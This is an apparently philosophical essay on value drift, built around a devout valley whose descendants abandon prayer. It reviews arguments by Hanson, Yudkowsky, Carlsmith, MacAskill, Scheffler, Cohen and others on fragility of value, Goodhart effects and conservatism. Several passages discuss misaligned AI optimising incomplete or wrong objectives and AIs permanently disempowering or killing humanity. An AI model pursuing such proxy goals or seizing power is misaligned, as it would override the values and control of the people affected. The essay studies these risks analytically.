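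Another reader asked whether people are worse off for the interest in sex that evolution gave them at puberty, and whether they would get rid of it if they could. Few adults would, but they answer with the values that puberty gave them, just as the townspeople would answer with the values of the town. The example is a reminder that a change in values needn't be bad for the person who undergoes it. It is much weaker evidence about whether the change is good by the values the person had before.

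### Law or shared values

Hanson's relaxed attitude comes partly from asking what life among creatures with different values would be like. He once asked his law and economics students what sort of future robots they would want, and most wanted weak, stupid, short-lived ones of low status. At a workshop, about two dozen experts were willing to accept powerful robots, but mostly agreed that it was very important that the robots have the right values. Hanson thought both groups had missed something, and he compared the choice to emigrating. People who had to emigrate would want to live near people they already knew, in a place that valued their skills, sold good things cheaply and kept theft and violence in check. They wouldn't choose a country by its answers to a survey of values.

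Hanson argued that the same criteria apply to robots. While robots aren't vastly more capable than humans, people should want them to be productive and law-abiding partners. Later, when robots are far more capable, humans will be more like pensioners choosing a country to retire to, who mainly need the locals to respect their property. He thinks humans could live comfortably in whatever strange world the robots build if the robots use the same law among themselves as with humans.

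In *Seek Peace, Not Values*, Hanson turned this argument against the philosopher David Chalmers, who had written that a powerful machine with the wrong values would bring "disaster (relative to our values)". Chalmers wasn't assuming that the machine would be hostile. He thought that if it valued scientific progress and was merely neutral about human existence, we couldn't expect humans to survive in the long run. Hanson saw only the usual reasons for fearing foreigners:

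- **Strangers are frightening.** Our distant ancestors could keep the peace only with people who looked and acted like them. Hanson thinks that trade, contracts, law and treaties have made this fear a poor guide.
- **Rich strangers may outbid us.** They might buy up scarce things such as houses with a view of the sea. But this gets worse if they share our tastes, since people who prefer mountains will leave the sea views alone.
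- **Strangers may attack or rob us.** Hanson takes this danger seriously, but he thinks that peace on a large scale depends much more on making commitments and monitoring important actions than on similarity.

After readers misunderstood him, he added that he wasn't claiming robots' values make no difference, only that worrying about them distracts people from more useful precautions. He recommended that humans and robots live intermingled and use similar institutions within each group and between them.

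The weak point in Hanson's argument is whether the law would survive a large difference in power. One reader asked what would happen if the robots wanted to turn everything into paperclips, and added that markets were fair only where societies had stopped powerful people from cheating. Another pointed out that builders who can make robots value obeying the law can presumably give them other values too. So the choice between law and values may be less stark than Hanson makes it, because a robot's respect for the law may depend on its values.

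Katja Grace, who agreed with Hanson that law would matter more in practice, noticed an ambiguity in "shared values". Two people who each value their own pleasure share a value in one sense, but neither benefits from the other having it. It makes no difference to Grace whether a stranger prefers pleasure or croquet. People who want AI to share human values mean instead that the AI should want humans to get what they value. Grace thought this would, in principle, be far better than trading with an AI that had different aims. She likened the difference to that between trading with the world economy and having a world economy that wanted above all to please you.

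Grace would still rely on law, because people can check whether a machine obeys the law more easily than they can check its values. It's difficult to predict what a more intelligent creature will do, and so to tell from its behaviour what it values. Large organisations already present this problem. A company that sets out to make cheap red paint may pollute a river along the way. With some effort, an inspector can find out whether the company gives its workers proper toilet breaks, but could hardly work out whether its policy on breaks is the best one by everybody's values. An AI's programmer may be confident about its values, but everyone else has to trust the programmer. Grace made an exception for a machine that quickly became powerful enough to control everything, because its values would then probably matter most.

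These are good reasons to use law to protect people, but law can't protect everything that people value. A founder may want to pray, and he may also want the valley to be devout after he dies. Property rights and religious tolerance protect only the first wish, because his descendants break no law by closing the chapel. Hanson calls wishes like the second "meddling preferences" and says that concerns about peace and productivity usually outweigh them. That may well be true for someone choosing a country to retire to, but an argument about value drift is mostly about preferences for the wider world. Once the founders are dead, they no longer need law to protect their lives and property, but the valley can still match or violate their wishes for it.

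Nesov's later writing shows how much our judgement of a future depends on what we compare it with. *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline*, written about fifteen years after the original debate, describes a future rather like Hanson's retirement. ("Baseline" here means the outcome Nesov considers likely, not a standard of comparison.) Nesov thinks AIs will probably end up far more powerful than humans but care about them at least slightly. Such AIs would need very little of their resources to keep humans alive and comfortable. They would also have no use for human labour, so they would have no reason to mistreat people the way farmers mistreat animals for profit. Some readers doubted this, and one pointed out that billionaires don't give a few dollars to everyone who could use them, even though they would barely notice the expense.

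Even if the optimistic part is right, Nesov counts this future as an enormous loss. He estimates that about four billion galaxies are within reach, and humanity would get only a tiny share of their resources. With so little matter, people could never grow to match the strongest AIs, and they would run out of resources sooner than they needed to. *Levels of Doom* distinguishes this outcome from both extinction and eutopia, an extremely good future. Participants can describe the same outcome by saying that humanity will be "OK", because it survives, or that humanity is doomed to permanent powerlessness. Hanson's retired humans, who watch the robots' world "in wonder", would live in a future that Nesov thinks people should try hard to avoid.

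### Losses that nobody can prevent

Nesov insisted in 2010 that the loss from drift is real even if it's impossible to avert. One reader disagreed, arguing that what people ought to desire depends partly on what is possible. The reader's example was someone whose ultimate aim is to square the circle, which means constructing a square with the same area as a given circle using only a compass and a straightedge. Someone who learns that this is impossible should stop trying to do it, and even stop wanting to.

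The reader is right about trying. Parents whose child has an incurable illness should stop paying for useless treatments, and they may be happier if they can stop hoping for a recovery. But it would be strange for them to conclude that the child's death was no loss. Squaring the circle is an unusual case because mathematicians have proved it impossible, so there is no possible world to rank in which someone succeeds. A valley that remains devout for a thousand years involves no contradiction, and people can judge that it would have been better than the town even if nobody could have brought it about.

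However, this defence of Nesov creates a difficulty for the argument by definition, which compares the drifted future with the best *feasible* one. If nobody can prevent drift, every feasible future is a drifted one, including x₀, and the formula may give little or no loss. To find a large loss, Nesov would have to compare the drifted future with one that people can't reach. But then it's unclear why he shouldn't choose an even better unreachable future, such as one in which the stars never burn out, and any future looks poor compared with that.

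The difficulty is smaller than it seems, because "impossible to prevent" can mean several things. One philosopher imagines a country that plainly ought to tax its citizens more progressively to help the poor, but whose middle-class majority makes this infeasible. The philosopher is torn, because demanding an infeasible reform seems odd, but dropping the demand would excuse the citizens for an obstacle they created.

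Drift may be similar. No single founder can stop competition from reshaping the valley, but a large group might. A world government could ban practices that give their adopters an advantage, or states could agree to avoid them. If defence became much easier than attack, communities could live as they liked despite the pressure to compete. These may all be unlikely, and a world government may be dangerous, but none is impossible the way squaring the circle is. When people say that nobody can prevent drift, they often mean that not enough people will cooperate or that the remedy is too risky. In either case, a future without drift is still feasible for humanity as a whole, and the formula still applies.

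It doesn't follow that anyone has a duty to prevent drift. One reader mocked Nesov's argument by saying it would be great to be the undisputed ruler of the universe. The reader thought this unlikely, wasn't trying to achieve it and even believed that trying would be counterproductive, and asked how defeatist that was. It isn't defeatist, because the reader still thinks ruling the universe would be great and has sensible reasons for not trying. Nesov's complaint applies only to people who decide that a goal is worthless because it's out of reach. Another reader said that "everything is always OK", because being OK is a state of mind that people will reach one way or another, by changing their own minds if they can't change the world. But this reader still ranked futures and thought that those with our values were worth a great deal, so it's possible to accept a loss without denying it.

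Whether anyone has a duty to act against drift would depend on how likely the action is to work, what it would sacrifice and how far one generation may steer the values of the next. In the example, a founder who thinks the government he could set up has an even chance of becoming a tyranny shouldn't set it up just to reach the likely future without drift, even though he believes the town will fall 60 points short of the best feasible future. He still has a practical reason to remember those 60 points. Hanson saw little point in trying to coordinate against drift "anytime soon", and a judgement like that can go out of date. If a safer way of preserving the founders' values turned up, a founder who had talked himself into liking the town would see no reason to look into it.

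## How much is lost when values change a little?

The argument by definition doesn't settle how much is lost when values drift. Yudkowsky's *Value is Fragile* argues that the loss could be nearly total. He claims that human value has several parts and that some of them, though not all, are so important that losing just one would leave the future almost worthless, even if every other part survived.

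Boredom is one of Yudkowsky's examples. If later people kept every human value except the dislike of repetition, they might search for the best possible hour and then replay it for as long as the stars last. In *An even deeper atheism*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith recalls two more of Yudkowsky's examples. People who no longer cared about contact with reality might spend their lives in machines that feed them pleasant illusions, and a civilisation that placed no value on consciousness might consist of thriving beings who feel nothing. *In Praise of Boredom* lists sympathy, boredom and consciousness first among the things whose loss would remove most of the future's expected value. Even one of these values can be complicated. Human boredom, for example, is selective, since hardly anyone wants to get bored with breathing.

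Carlsmith, following Katja Grace, notes that these are rather special ways of being slightly different. Ceasing to care whether anyone is conscious is a small change only in the sense that it removes one item from a list. But Yudkowsky has also made a broader claim. He thinks that if someone wrote down an exact definition of worthwhile happiness and began to alter it at random, the value of a world that an AI built to match the altered definition would fall rapidly. This claim matters more for drift, because a society's values may shift a little in many directions without losing any one item entirely.

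### From a small difference to a large loss

The main argument for fragility is a version of Goodhart's law, which says that a good measure of something tends to stop being one when people try hard to raise it. Suppose the valley's steward judges devotion by the hours people spend in chapel. When families are left to themselves, the two are fairly well correlated. If the steward can only ring the bell louder, more hours will probably bring a little more devotion. But if he can do whatever he likes, he will lock everyone inside, and the hours will no longer measure their devotion.

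Carlsmith argues more generally that two sets of values may agree in the situations people normally meet but diverge over the far larger range that a powerful optimiser searches. The future that scores highest on the slightly wrong values is then, on average, no better by the right ones than a random arrangement of matter. He adds that this argument isn't conclusive without an explanation of when and why the values diverge. In the steward's case, they diverge because locks produce hours with less effort than faith does. There may be no such shortcut when two sets of values count mostly the same things as good in themselves.

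The argument also depends on how hard anyone optimises. The townspeople want to be rich, but they sleep late, sometimes feed a monk, and leave the hilltop alone because nobody has thought of a use for it. Much of what the founders valued could survive because nobody gets around to replacing it, but it would be unlikely to survive under a ruler with the power and the wish to put every acre to whatever use ranks highest.

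### Differences between people

Yudkowsky worries mainly about machines, but Carlsmith points out that nothing in the argument is specific to them. Some of Carlsmith's friends would be content with endlessly repeated bliss, or with a good life inside an illusion. If they still held those views on reflection, a universe designed to suit them would be nearly worthless by Yudkowsky's values. On most practical questions, classical utilitarians, who want as much happiness and as little suffering as possible, agree with negative utilitarians, who care only about reducing suffering. But given unlimited power, classical utilitarians would fill the universe with bliss, while negative utilitarians might prefer it empty. Even two classical utilitarians with slightly different ideas of perfect pleasure could each regard the other's universe as wasted.

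The same reasoning applies to one person over time. Reading a book, falling in love or even having indigestion changes a person's values at least slightly. Anyone who took fragility seriously enough would have to conclude that they could trust only their present self with the future. Carlsmith says that a set of premises leads toward this conclusion, but he doesn't accept it. He thinks the premises are questionable, and that a great many humans would do far better with the universe than a paperclip machine would.

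He is sceptical of the easy answer that humans would agree on reflection. That may be true, but he calls it a convenient hypothesis that still needs a defence. Without it, the valley's values would not need two hundred years to drift too far. The founders' own children, raised in the rule and faithful to it, would already differ from their parents enough to lose almost everything if they had the power to optimise hard. That is hard to believe, and whether it's true depends on how the founders' values combine the different things they care about.

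### Ten goods and one unit of resources

Suppose the founders care about ten goods, with prayer as the tenth, and have one unit of resources to divide among them. Write x₁ to x₁₀ for the shares. Suppose first that total value is the sum of the square roots of the shares, so that each good matters separately and each extra bit of it matters less than the last. The founders do best by giving every good a tenth:

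10 × √(1/10) ≈ 3.16.

Their descendants care about the other nine goods exactly as the founders did but ignore prayer. They give each of the nine a ninth, and by the founders' values the result is

9 × √(1/9) = 3.00.

The loss is about 5 per cent. Suppose instead that total value is the product of the ten shares, so that each good is worth something only if all the others are present. Equal shares are again best for the founders, and the descendants again give nothing to prayer. That makes the product zero, so the founders would regard the whole town as worthless.

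Most drift is partial. The descendants might still care about prayer, but less than the founders did. The table represents this with the descendants' weight for prayer. In the sum, that weight multiplies the square root of prayer's share, and in the product it is the exponent on that share. The other nine goods keep a weight of one.

| Descendants' weight for prayer | Loss if value is a sum of square roots | Loss if value is a product |
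|---|---|---|
| One half | 1% | 16% |
| One tenth | 4% | 74% |
| Zero | 5% | 100% |

Even the product falls fairly little when values change moderately. It falls to zero only when a good disappears altogether, which fits Yudkowsky's examples better than his claim about random alterations. The founders' children, who care almost as much about prayer as their parents do, would lose very little by either measure.

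In a third shape, value is proportional to the resources spent, and some uses are far more efficient than others. The best plan is then to put everything into the most efficient use. If the descendants agree about which use that is, they can disagree about the others without losing any value. If they pick another that is a thousandth as efficient, 99.9 per cent of the value is lost. A small difference in ranking is enough to cause this loss, even if everyone still values the same goods, so this shape best supports Carlsmith's worry about the two utilitarians.

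### When the list is incomplete

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) treats the case of the missing good more generally. In its model, a person cares about several attributes of the world and gives a robot a goal that mentions only some of them. More of any attribute is always better for the person, and more of any listed attribute counts as better for the robot. A physical limit forces trade-offs among the attributes, and each attribute has a minimum level.

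Their first theorem is that if the robot's work settles down to a final state, every attribute missing from the list is at its lowest level there. If an unlisted attribute were any higher, the robot could lower it slightly and use the freed resources to raise a listed one. That would improve its score, so the state wouldn't be final.

This needn't be a disaster, because the lowest level may be tolerable. The second theorem gives the condition for disaster, which is that for every level of value, however low, the achievable states at or above it form a closed and bounded set. This roughly means that no attribute can increase without limit while overall value stays up. When the condition holds, optimising any incomplete list eventually brings the person down to any given level or below, provided that a neglected attribute can fall far enough. Without the boundedness condition, this guarantee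 fails for at least one incomplete list.

One example of the model is a website that ranks posts. Its designer cares about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the well-being of the community, and value is the sum of the four. The sum of their squares can't exceed 100. When the robot optimised any two of the attributes, total value rose at first and then fell below where it had started. The best possible state has all four attributes at 5, for a total of 20. Raising two of them as high as possible brings each to about 7.1 and leaves the others at zero, for a total of 14.1. That is a loss, but 70 per cent of the achievable value remains, because in this calculation the neglected attributes don't fall below zero.

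A change of values that drops one good works like an incomplete list, so the theorems apply to the valley if their conditions hold there. One condition is that the descendants never have enough. If their wish for grain and cloth levels off, they will eventually stop clearing the forest, even if they place no value on trees. The other condition is that something the founders cared about can get much worse. Prayer can only fall to zero. But if the founders also hated cruelty and their descendants became indifferent to it, a mill that runs on the labour of tortured animals could make the valley's value, by the founders' standards, fall far below zero. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also find that the person can do better by revising the list as the work goes on, which the founders can't do because they are dead.

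Their model covers only values that leave something out. *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues, 2026) reports a criticism by Neth, who thinks that simplified values that still respond to every attribute deserve as much study. The paper also gives several more general results. In one, the world has a finite number of possible states, and humans and an agent each score every state between 0 and 1. If humans give no state a perfect score, a single disagreement is enough to make catastrophe possible. The paper's example is a railway junction with four settings, where the agent agrees with the humans about three but gives the top score to the setting that makes two trains collide.

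People are better protected when they consider more states perfect. Suppose that humans give a perfect score to 20 states out of 100. An agent certain to end in the worst state would have to overrate that state and underrate all 20 perfect ones, which makes 21 disagreements. But the result only concerns what is possible, and it counts a difference in values as small if there are few disagreements, however large each one is. No one expects two centuries of slightly laxer rules to produce descendants who agree with the founders about 99 futures in 100 but love the one the founders consider worst.

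### Does the argument prove too much?

In September 2025 Yudkowsky and Nate Soares published a book arguing that superhuman AI would kill everyone. In *If Anything Changes, All Value Dies?*, Hanson (2025) summarized them as arguing that knowing how natural selection or training shaped a mind tells us little about what it will want in new circumstances. For example, nobody would have predicted ice cream or contraception from the pressures that formed human appetites. In his summary, they also argue that joyful or otherwise valuable states of mind are rare, so an unpredictable process is unlikely to produce them. Hanson objected that this seems "to prove way too much", because it applies equally to any descendants whom selection or training has changed, including human ones.

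Hanson's objection refutes Carlsmith's argument only if at least some changed human descendants would create a good deal of value. Without that premise, someone could accept the objection and conclude that changed human descendants would be a disaster too, as Carlsmith's premises imply. Most people believe the premise, but partly because they judge by the values that earlier changes gave them. History is also a poor test of the claim about hard optimisation, because no past society had the power to use everything within reach for one purpose.

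Hanson's objections to the premises are stronger. He thinks that joy and happiness are probably common among possible minds, that a creature's past selection or training allows some prediction of what it will want, and that people may keep influencing their successors for a long time through reward and punishment. This continuing influence resembles the list that its owner can revise. One reader supported the claim about prediction by arguing that a liking for ice cream was predictable, since evolved creatures need quick ways to detect useful things like sugar, and quick detectors are easy to fool. Another answered that nobody could have predicted poetry, chess or monasticism in this way. If the second reader is right, even the founders' devotion was an accident that no one could have predicted from the conditions that produced it. Hanson's point about joy would fully answer Yudkowsky only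 if joy were enough, because on the product view a joyful future that lacked one of the other goods would still be worth nothing.

### How narrow is the target?

In the ten-goods example the founders' values are simple and known. In *No Easy Eutopia*, Moorhouse and MacAskill (2025) ask how demanding moral views tend to be. They give extinction a value of 0 and the best feasible future, one at least as good as the 99.99th percentile of ways things could go, a value of 1. A future is worth 0.5 if it is as good as an even gamble between those two, and any future worth more than 0.5 is "mostly great". They assume that a moral view can rank all such gambles consistently, which some reasonable views can't. A view is "fussy" if very few likely futures, say under 1 per cent, are mostly great by its standards when people make no more effort than today to bring about the best outcomes. Otherwise it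 is "easygoing".

Their test case is a "common-sense utopia", in which a hundred billion happy people live in freedom and abundance, with nature restored and little animal suffering. Even this future could contain a serious flaw that its inhabitants never noticed. They might own digital minds and treat them as tools. They might pursue pleasure when knowledge and friendship matter more, or the reverse. They might never settle billions of galaxies that could have held good lives.

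To show how one flaw could remove so much value, Moorhouse and MacAskill treat the value of the future as a product of N independent factors, each drawn at random between 0 and 1. Each factor averages 0.5, so the average product is 2⁻ᴺ, which halves with each added factor. With five factors, the average future is worth about 0.03, a future at the 75th percentile is worth 0.034, and one at the 99.9th percentile is worth 0.48. Only about one future in 65 would be worth 0.24 or more, half the value at the 99.9th percentile.

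*Thoughts on William MacAskill's Better Futures* argues that MacAskill understates the implications. If there are hundreds of factors, the average future might have something like 10⁻²⁰ of the value of a near-best one, and improving the future would then matter astronomically more than surviving to see it. In the toy model, about 66 factors are enough to produce that figure. One weakness of the model is that nobody knows how many factors there are, and counting "health" as ten factors instead of one changes the answer about 500-fold. The factors also may not be independent, since a society that is careful about one moral question will probably be careful about others.

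The second half of the essay, which doesn't rely on this model, considers views on which value is proportional to resources, with no upper limit. It argues that they are fussy for two reasons. To achieve most of the possible value, civilisation would have to use most of the 20 billion galaxies that Moorhouse and MacAskill count as within reach. Even a perfect Milky Way would achieve only one part in 20 billion. Civilisation would also have to use those galaxies in nearly the best way, because the best uses of resources are probably far better than ordinary ones. This is the third shape from the valley example, on a larger scale.

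A ceiling on value might seem to help, because a modest civilisation could get close to it. It doesn't help if the ceiling applies to the whole universe, since humanity's contribution would be so small that each extra galaxy would add about as much as the last. If the ceiling applies only to the difference humanity makes, the answer depends on how the view combines good and bad things:

- **Separately.** The view applies one limit to the total good and another to the total bad, then adds the results. Suppose common-sense utopia, which fits around a single star, gets at least halfway to the upper limit. If bad things count symmetrically, one star system full of them gets at least halfway to the lower limit. A civilisation spread over 10²² stars would then fail to be mostly great if one part in 10²² went badly.
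- **Jointly.** The view subtracts the bad from the good first and applies the limit to what remains. This is easygoing, because a future can contain a lot of suffering and still score well. But it has an odd consequence. A million galaxies of horrors that enough good things exactly balance are worth the same as extinction, and adding one common-sense utopia around one star would make that future mostly great.

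Moorhouse and MacAskill conclude that most plausible views are fussy. They reach this conclusion partly by rejecting the joint view for its odd implications, but the views they keep have odd implications too. Someone who thinks value is proportional to resources should prefer a 0.001 per cent chance of a near-best future, with extinction otherwise, to a guaranteed common-sense utopia. Anyone who finds that harder to accept than a million balanced galaxies has reason to hold a more easygoing view. The founders' view might also be easygoing, if they only wanted one devout valley.

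A future worth a tiny fraction of the best possible one can still be worth a lot in absolute terms. In the *Better Futures discussion thread with Fin Moorhouse*, Moorhouse concedes that measuring futures as fractions of the best one has a "missing mood". He says it makes a future worth a hundred-thousandth of the best sound barren, when our own world with all the harm removed might be worth no more than that.

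### Could later people find the target anyway?

A narrow target is less of a problem if people aim at it. In *Convergence and Compromise*, Forethought doubts that most people with power will come to hold the correct moral view and act on it. People today agree about health and wealth mostly because these are useful for almost any purpose, and the agreement may end once technology lets them pursue their final aims directly. People have also done little moral reflection so far, and their views may diverge as they do more. Similarly, two walkers who leave the same spot in different directions are still close after ten metres but may be very far apart after a hundred miles.

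If there is a moral truth, people may find it so alien that they don't care about it once they learn it, or prefer not to learn it. If there isn't, nothing seems to make different people converge on the same values. Even two classical utilitarians would have to agree on which experiences are best and which physical structures produce them most efficiently. Carlsmith raises the same worry, and Forethought answers that shared human preferences are too weak to settle such details.

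Forethought is more hopeful about trade. Even if only a minority holds the correct view, perhaps as few as one person in a million, trade may let both sides get nearly all they want. For example, people with common-sense values could take the Milky Way, and total utilitarians, who want the greatest sum of well-being, could take the other galaxies. Groups can also share resources by creating something they both value, such as beings who are both blissful and wise if one group values bliss and the other wisdom.

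The ten-goods example shows how much value a small share of the land can recover. Suppose a few monks hold 1 per cent of the valley and devote it to prayer, while the town divides the rest equally among the other nine goods. If value is a sum of square roots, the loss falls from 5 per cent to about 2. If it is a product, the valley's value rises from zero to 24 per cent of the best achievable. Trade could increase the monks' share, since they can pray on a hillside as well as by the river, and a merchant might give them ten acres of hillside for one acre of riverside. So the fragility in Yudkowsky's examples, where everything depends on not losing one good entirely, takes relatively few resources to repair.

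Trade helps much less when value is proportional to resources, because each side then wants all the galaxies and has one exacting use for them. Similar values can even make matters worse. Two groups who both prize worship but serve different gods have less to offer each other than either has to offer an environmentalist. Trade also gives people an opening for threats. Someone who cares nothing for animals could threaten to torture them unless those who do care hand over their resources. Forethought's results depend heavily on whether anyone carries such threats out:

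| Kind of view | Mostly great future through trade, without threats | With some threats carried out |
|---|---|---|
| Value proportional to resources, no ceiling | Generally no | Uncertain, or unlikely if bad things weigh heavily |
| Ceiling, good and bad counted separately | Yes | Unlikely |
| Ceiling, good and bad counted jointly | Yes | Likely, unless bad things weigh heavily |

These are judgements about broad types of view, and the essay's authors say they haven't studied threats in depth. The essay's one overall estimate is MacAskill's personal one. He once thought that the expected value of the future, if humanity survives, was below 1 per cent of what it could be. The arguments about convergence and trade moved him close to 10 per cent, and after more analysis he settled on 5 to 10 per cent. His estimate includes every cause of the shortfall, so it doesn't measure the loss from drift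 alone.

Trade could also fail for more ordinary reasons. A few people might hold all the power, with nobody among them who has the right values. A majority might ban what a minority most wants to do, as the valley's merchants would if they outlawed monasteries because of the noise from the bells. Trade also fails if nobody proposes it. If nobody in the valley wants to pray any more, and the founders left no trust to bargain on their behalf, nobody will make the merchants an offer for the hillside, even if they would accept very little for it.

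## Is the disappearance of our values itself a loss?

When nobody in the valley wants to pray any more, the founders have lost everyone who shared their values, but people in the valley may still pray. Talk of "losing our values" fails to distinguish between holding a value and fulfilling it. People hold a value when they judge and choose by it, and a future fulfils a value to the extent that it ranks high by that value. Either can happen without the other.

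| | The future fulfils the reference values | The future is optimised for something else |
|---|---|---|
| **People of the time hold them** | The founders' plan works, and devout villagers live in a praying valley | Bostrom's all-work-and-no-fun world, where competition produces a life that nobody wants |
| **Many or all no longer hold them** | Nesov's world, which one authority keeps good by our standard while the inhabitants' preferences vary | The trading town, whose people live without prayer and don't miss it |

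Only the two futures in the right-hand column meet the definition of drift. Values can go unfulfilled without drift. A flood that drowned a devout village would ruin the founders' hopes, but nothing would be steering the valley towards another goal.

Bostrom's world of endless drudgery comes from his paper "The Future of Human Evolution". Anyone there who takes an evening off for music is outcompeted by someone who doesn't, so music disappears even if everyone wants it. The scenario stays in the top row only as long as people mind the drudgery. If competition also eliminates those who mind, later generations will love the drudgery, and the scenario moves to the bottom row. By the founders' values, the world may even have improved, since there is less misery in it. Yet many people would find it more disturbing, because nobody is left who knows that anything is missing. Supporters of the conservation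 view, who count the disappearance of existing values as a loss in itself, take that reaction seriously.

In Nesov's world, as in the valley with the trust, the old values still have to guide something, even if they guide none of the inhabitants.

### The case for caring only about fulfilment

Suppose the founders think that nobody should beat a child. In one future, everyone agrees with them, but poverty and drink are so common that most children are beaten anyway. In another, nobody has thought about it, and no child is ever beaten. Anyone who cares about children will choose the second future. The founders' value is about what happens to children, so other people's opinions matter to it only because they affect how children are treated.

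Most people would probably like a third future even better, where no child is beaten and everyone thinks beating children is wrong. This preference has a practical explanation, since people who condemn beating will stop it if it starts again, while people who have never thought about it may not. A reader of Nesov's post asked whether it matters more that future people share one's values or that those values are fulfilled, and whether the point of sharing them is to get other people to help fulfill them. If it is, losing the people who hold a value is serious for practical reasons, and stops being serious once the value will reliably be fulfilled without them.

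Some values, however, can't be fulfilled unless somebody holds them. The founders want sincere prayer, and a machine that plays recorded psalms in an empty chapel doesn't provide it. Friendship and love for one's children also require people who value them. If the last believer dies, the founders' wish for sincere prayer fails, and even someone who cares only about fulfilment can count that as a loss. This explains much of the regret people feel about vanished values without assuming that their disappearance is bad in itself.

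The fulfilment view would have little appeal if people cared only about their own satisfaction, because then nothing that happened after their deaths could matter to them. Nobody would take the bribe in exchange for their family's torture, which is already evidence that people care about more than their own satisfaction. In *The Afterlife*, the moral philosopher Samuel Scheffler (2012) asks his audience to suppose that they will live a normal lifespan, but that an asteroid will destroy the earth thirty days after they die. He thinks few people would dismiss this because they won't be there to see it. Scheffler answers the objection that people only want to avoid being upset now by arguing that the thought of the asteroid wouldn't upset them unless the later event already mattered to them.

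The asteroid kills people's families, which could explain the whole reaction. So Scheffler turns to P. D. James's novel *The Children of Men*, in which humans have become infertile and the last generation is growing old. Nobody has to die early, and there are no future people to suffer. Scheffler still expects apathy and despair. He admits that he is guessing about imaginary situations and describing only his own attitudes and those of whoever shares them. But he also has an everyday example in people who work cheerfully on a cure for cancer that they don't expect to see in their lifetimes. Many would lose heart if they learned that humanity would die out soon after them. They evidently want the disease cured, not only the satisfaction of having cured it.

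### Wanting what we value to last

Scheffler draws another conclusion from the same examples, and this one favours the conservation view. He thinks that valuing something involves believing it is valuable, but also being prone to certain emotions about it, thinking those emotions are deserved, and treating facts about it as reasons to act. He finds "something approaching a conceptual connection" between valuing a thing and wanting it to last. If a founder said he treasured the chapel but didn't care whether it burned down, his neighbours would doubt that he treasured it.

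People die, so they can't look after what they value for long. Wills are one remedy, and traditions are a stronger one. Scheffler describes traditions as practices that people set up to preserve what they value for longer than any one generation. Someone who belongs to a tradition can think of later members as sharing their values, and of themselves as looking after those values in the meantime. Scheffler says the future can then feel like a party they had to leave early rather than a gathering of strangers. If the founders could see the trading town, it would seem to them like a gathering of strangers.

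The political philosopher G. A. Cohen defends a bolder claim in *Rescuing conservatism* (2011), which argues for a bias towards keeping what is valuable, even when something more valuable could replace it. In his example, someone happily destroys a fine statue because doing so makes it possible to produce a slightly better one. Cohen thinks this person has mistreated the statue by regarding it as a mere "vessel of aesthetic value". For Cohen, caring about a valuable thing means caring about that particular thing, which is separate from caring about how much value the world contains. A sufficiently great improvement can outweigh the bias, and Cohen concedes that the bias means giving up some value. He also mentions two other reasons for keeping things: a thing may be special to someone because of their relationship to it, and people should accept some things as given instead of trying to reshape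 everything.

Together these ideas make a good case for the founders. Suppose their descendants had taken up astronomy instead of trade. They watch the sky from the hilltop on every clear night and raise their children to be patient and curious. An impartial judge rates their way of life slightly above the founders'. Someone who counts only the amount of value will see a small gain. On Cohen's view, the valley has lost something that the gain doesn't make up for, because the founders' devotion was itself a valuable thing and astronomy is a different one. People can regret the change without thinking that astronomy is bad, or even that the change was a mistake overall.

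One critic doubts that Cohen's bias should extend to every valuable thing that exists. Nobody wants to swap their family for strangers they would get on with slightly better, but the critic thinks this is because love distorts people's preferences, in a way that is fortunate but not strictly rational. On this view, we should be glad that people are partial to those they love, but that gives us no reason to cherish every valuable object. The objection damages Cohen more than Scheffler, because Scheffler starts from what people are attached to, while Cohen thinks that existing valuable things deserve loyalty whether or not anyone is attached to them.

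Consequentialists, who judge acts by their results, can also accept many of Cohen's examples without his theory. *Value Conservatism and its Challenge to Consequentialism* (Sass, 2021) notes that they can count a thing's historical significance as part of what makes it valuable for its own sake. A chapel that its founders built by hand would then be worth more than an identical new one. On this approach, the end of a long tradition makes the outcome worse, so people who hold the outcome-only view can count it as a loss too.

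### Are values like statues?

Cohen and Scheffler mostly discuss valuable things, whereas value drift concerns the standards by which people value things. The two are easy to confuse because both can be called "values". Scheffler moves between preserving what we value and preserving our values. Seana Shiffrin raised the distinction in the title of her reply to his lectures, "Preserving the Valued or Preserving Valuing?"

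In the valley, either the chapel or the devotion could survive without the other. A trust could keep the chapel in perfect repair as a museum long after the last believer had died, or an earthquake could destroy it and leave the founders in exile, as devout as ever. So an argument for saving the chapel is an argument for saving devotion only if we add that devotion is itself worth treasuring. The founders certainly thought it was, but many values don't seem to be worth treasuring in themselves. Someone who hates toothache wants there to be no toothache, and if dentists abolished it, nobody would need to preserve the hatred.

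The argument applies best to values that are part of a way of life, such as a monastic rule, a craft or a tradition of hospitality. Scheffler includes practices and ways of life among the things that people want to last. The argument applies least well to a value treated only as a ranking of futures. The ranking V is an abstract object that exists whether or not anyone uses it, so it can't be destroyed in the way a statue can, although people can stop using it.

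Even then, it isn't obvious how closely later values must resemble the old ones to satisfy Scheffler's hope. One commentator allows that people may hope for the survival of their own values or perhaps of other values that descend from them. The trading town might meet the looser standard, because its people learned thrift and hard work from the founders' rule, and their interest in wealth grew out of those habits. But this would not console the founders, and a standard that any slow change can meet does little to protect anything. *Time, Value, and Collective Immortality* argues that Scheffler's examples are less closely tied to conservatism than he supposes. People could dread the end of humanity without having any special wish to preserve what they already value. That seems right about the asteroid, which destroys everything. To test for conservatism about values, we need an example in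 which people go on flourishing and only the values change. The astronomers are such an example, and people would probably react to it much more mildly than to the asteroid.

### Three kinds of conservatism

In *Conservatisms about the Valuable*, Nebel (2021) distinguishes three principles that could justify keeping a valuable thing when an equally good or better replacement is available. The first column of the table gives his names for them, and the last two columns apply them to the founders' devotion.

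| Principle | What there is reason to preserve | While some people still pray | Once nobody does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existential (Cohen) | Any existing thing that is valuable for its own sake | Keep the devotion, if it is valuable | Keep whatever replaced it, if that is valuable |
| Attitudinal (Scheffler) | Things worth valuing that we do value | Those who value the devotion have reason to keep it | The townspeople have no such reason |
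| Object-affecting (Nebel) | Things worth caring about for their own sake, when lasting is good for them | Keep the religious community, if lasting is good for it | Perhaps revive the community |

Cohen's principle has an awkward feature when we apply it to values, because the replacement soon becomes an existing thing too. Bader (2013), in *Finding Oneself in the Other*, a review of the book in which Cohen's essay appears, sets out the problem. Let x be the ordinary value of the existing thing and Δ(x) the extra weight it gets for existing. Then we should replace it with something of value y only if

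y − x > Δ(x).

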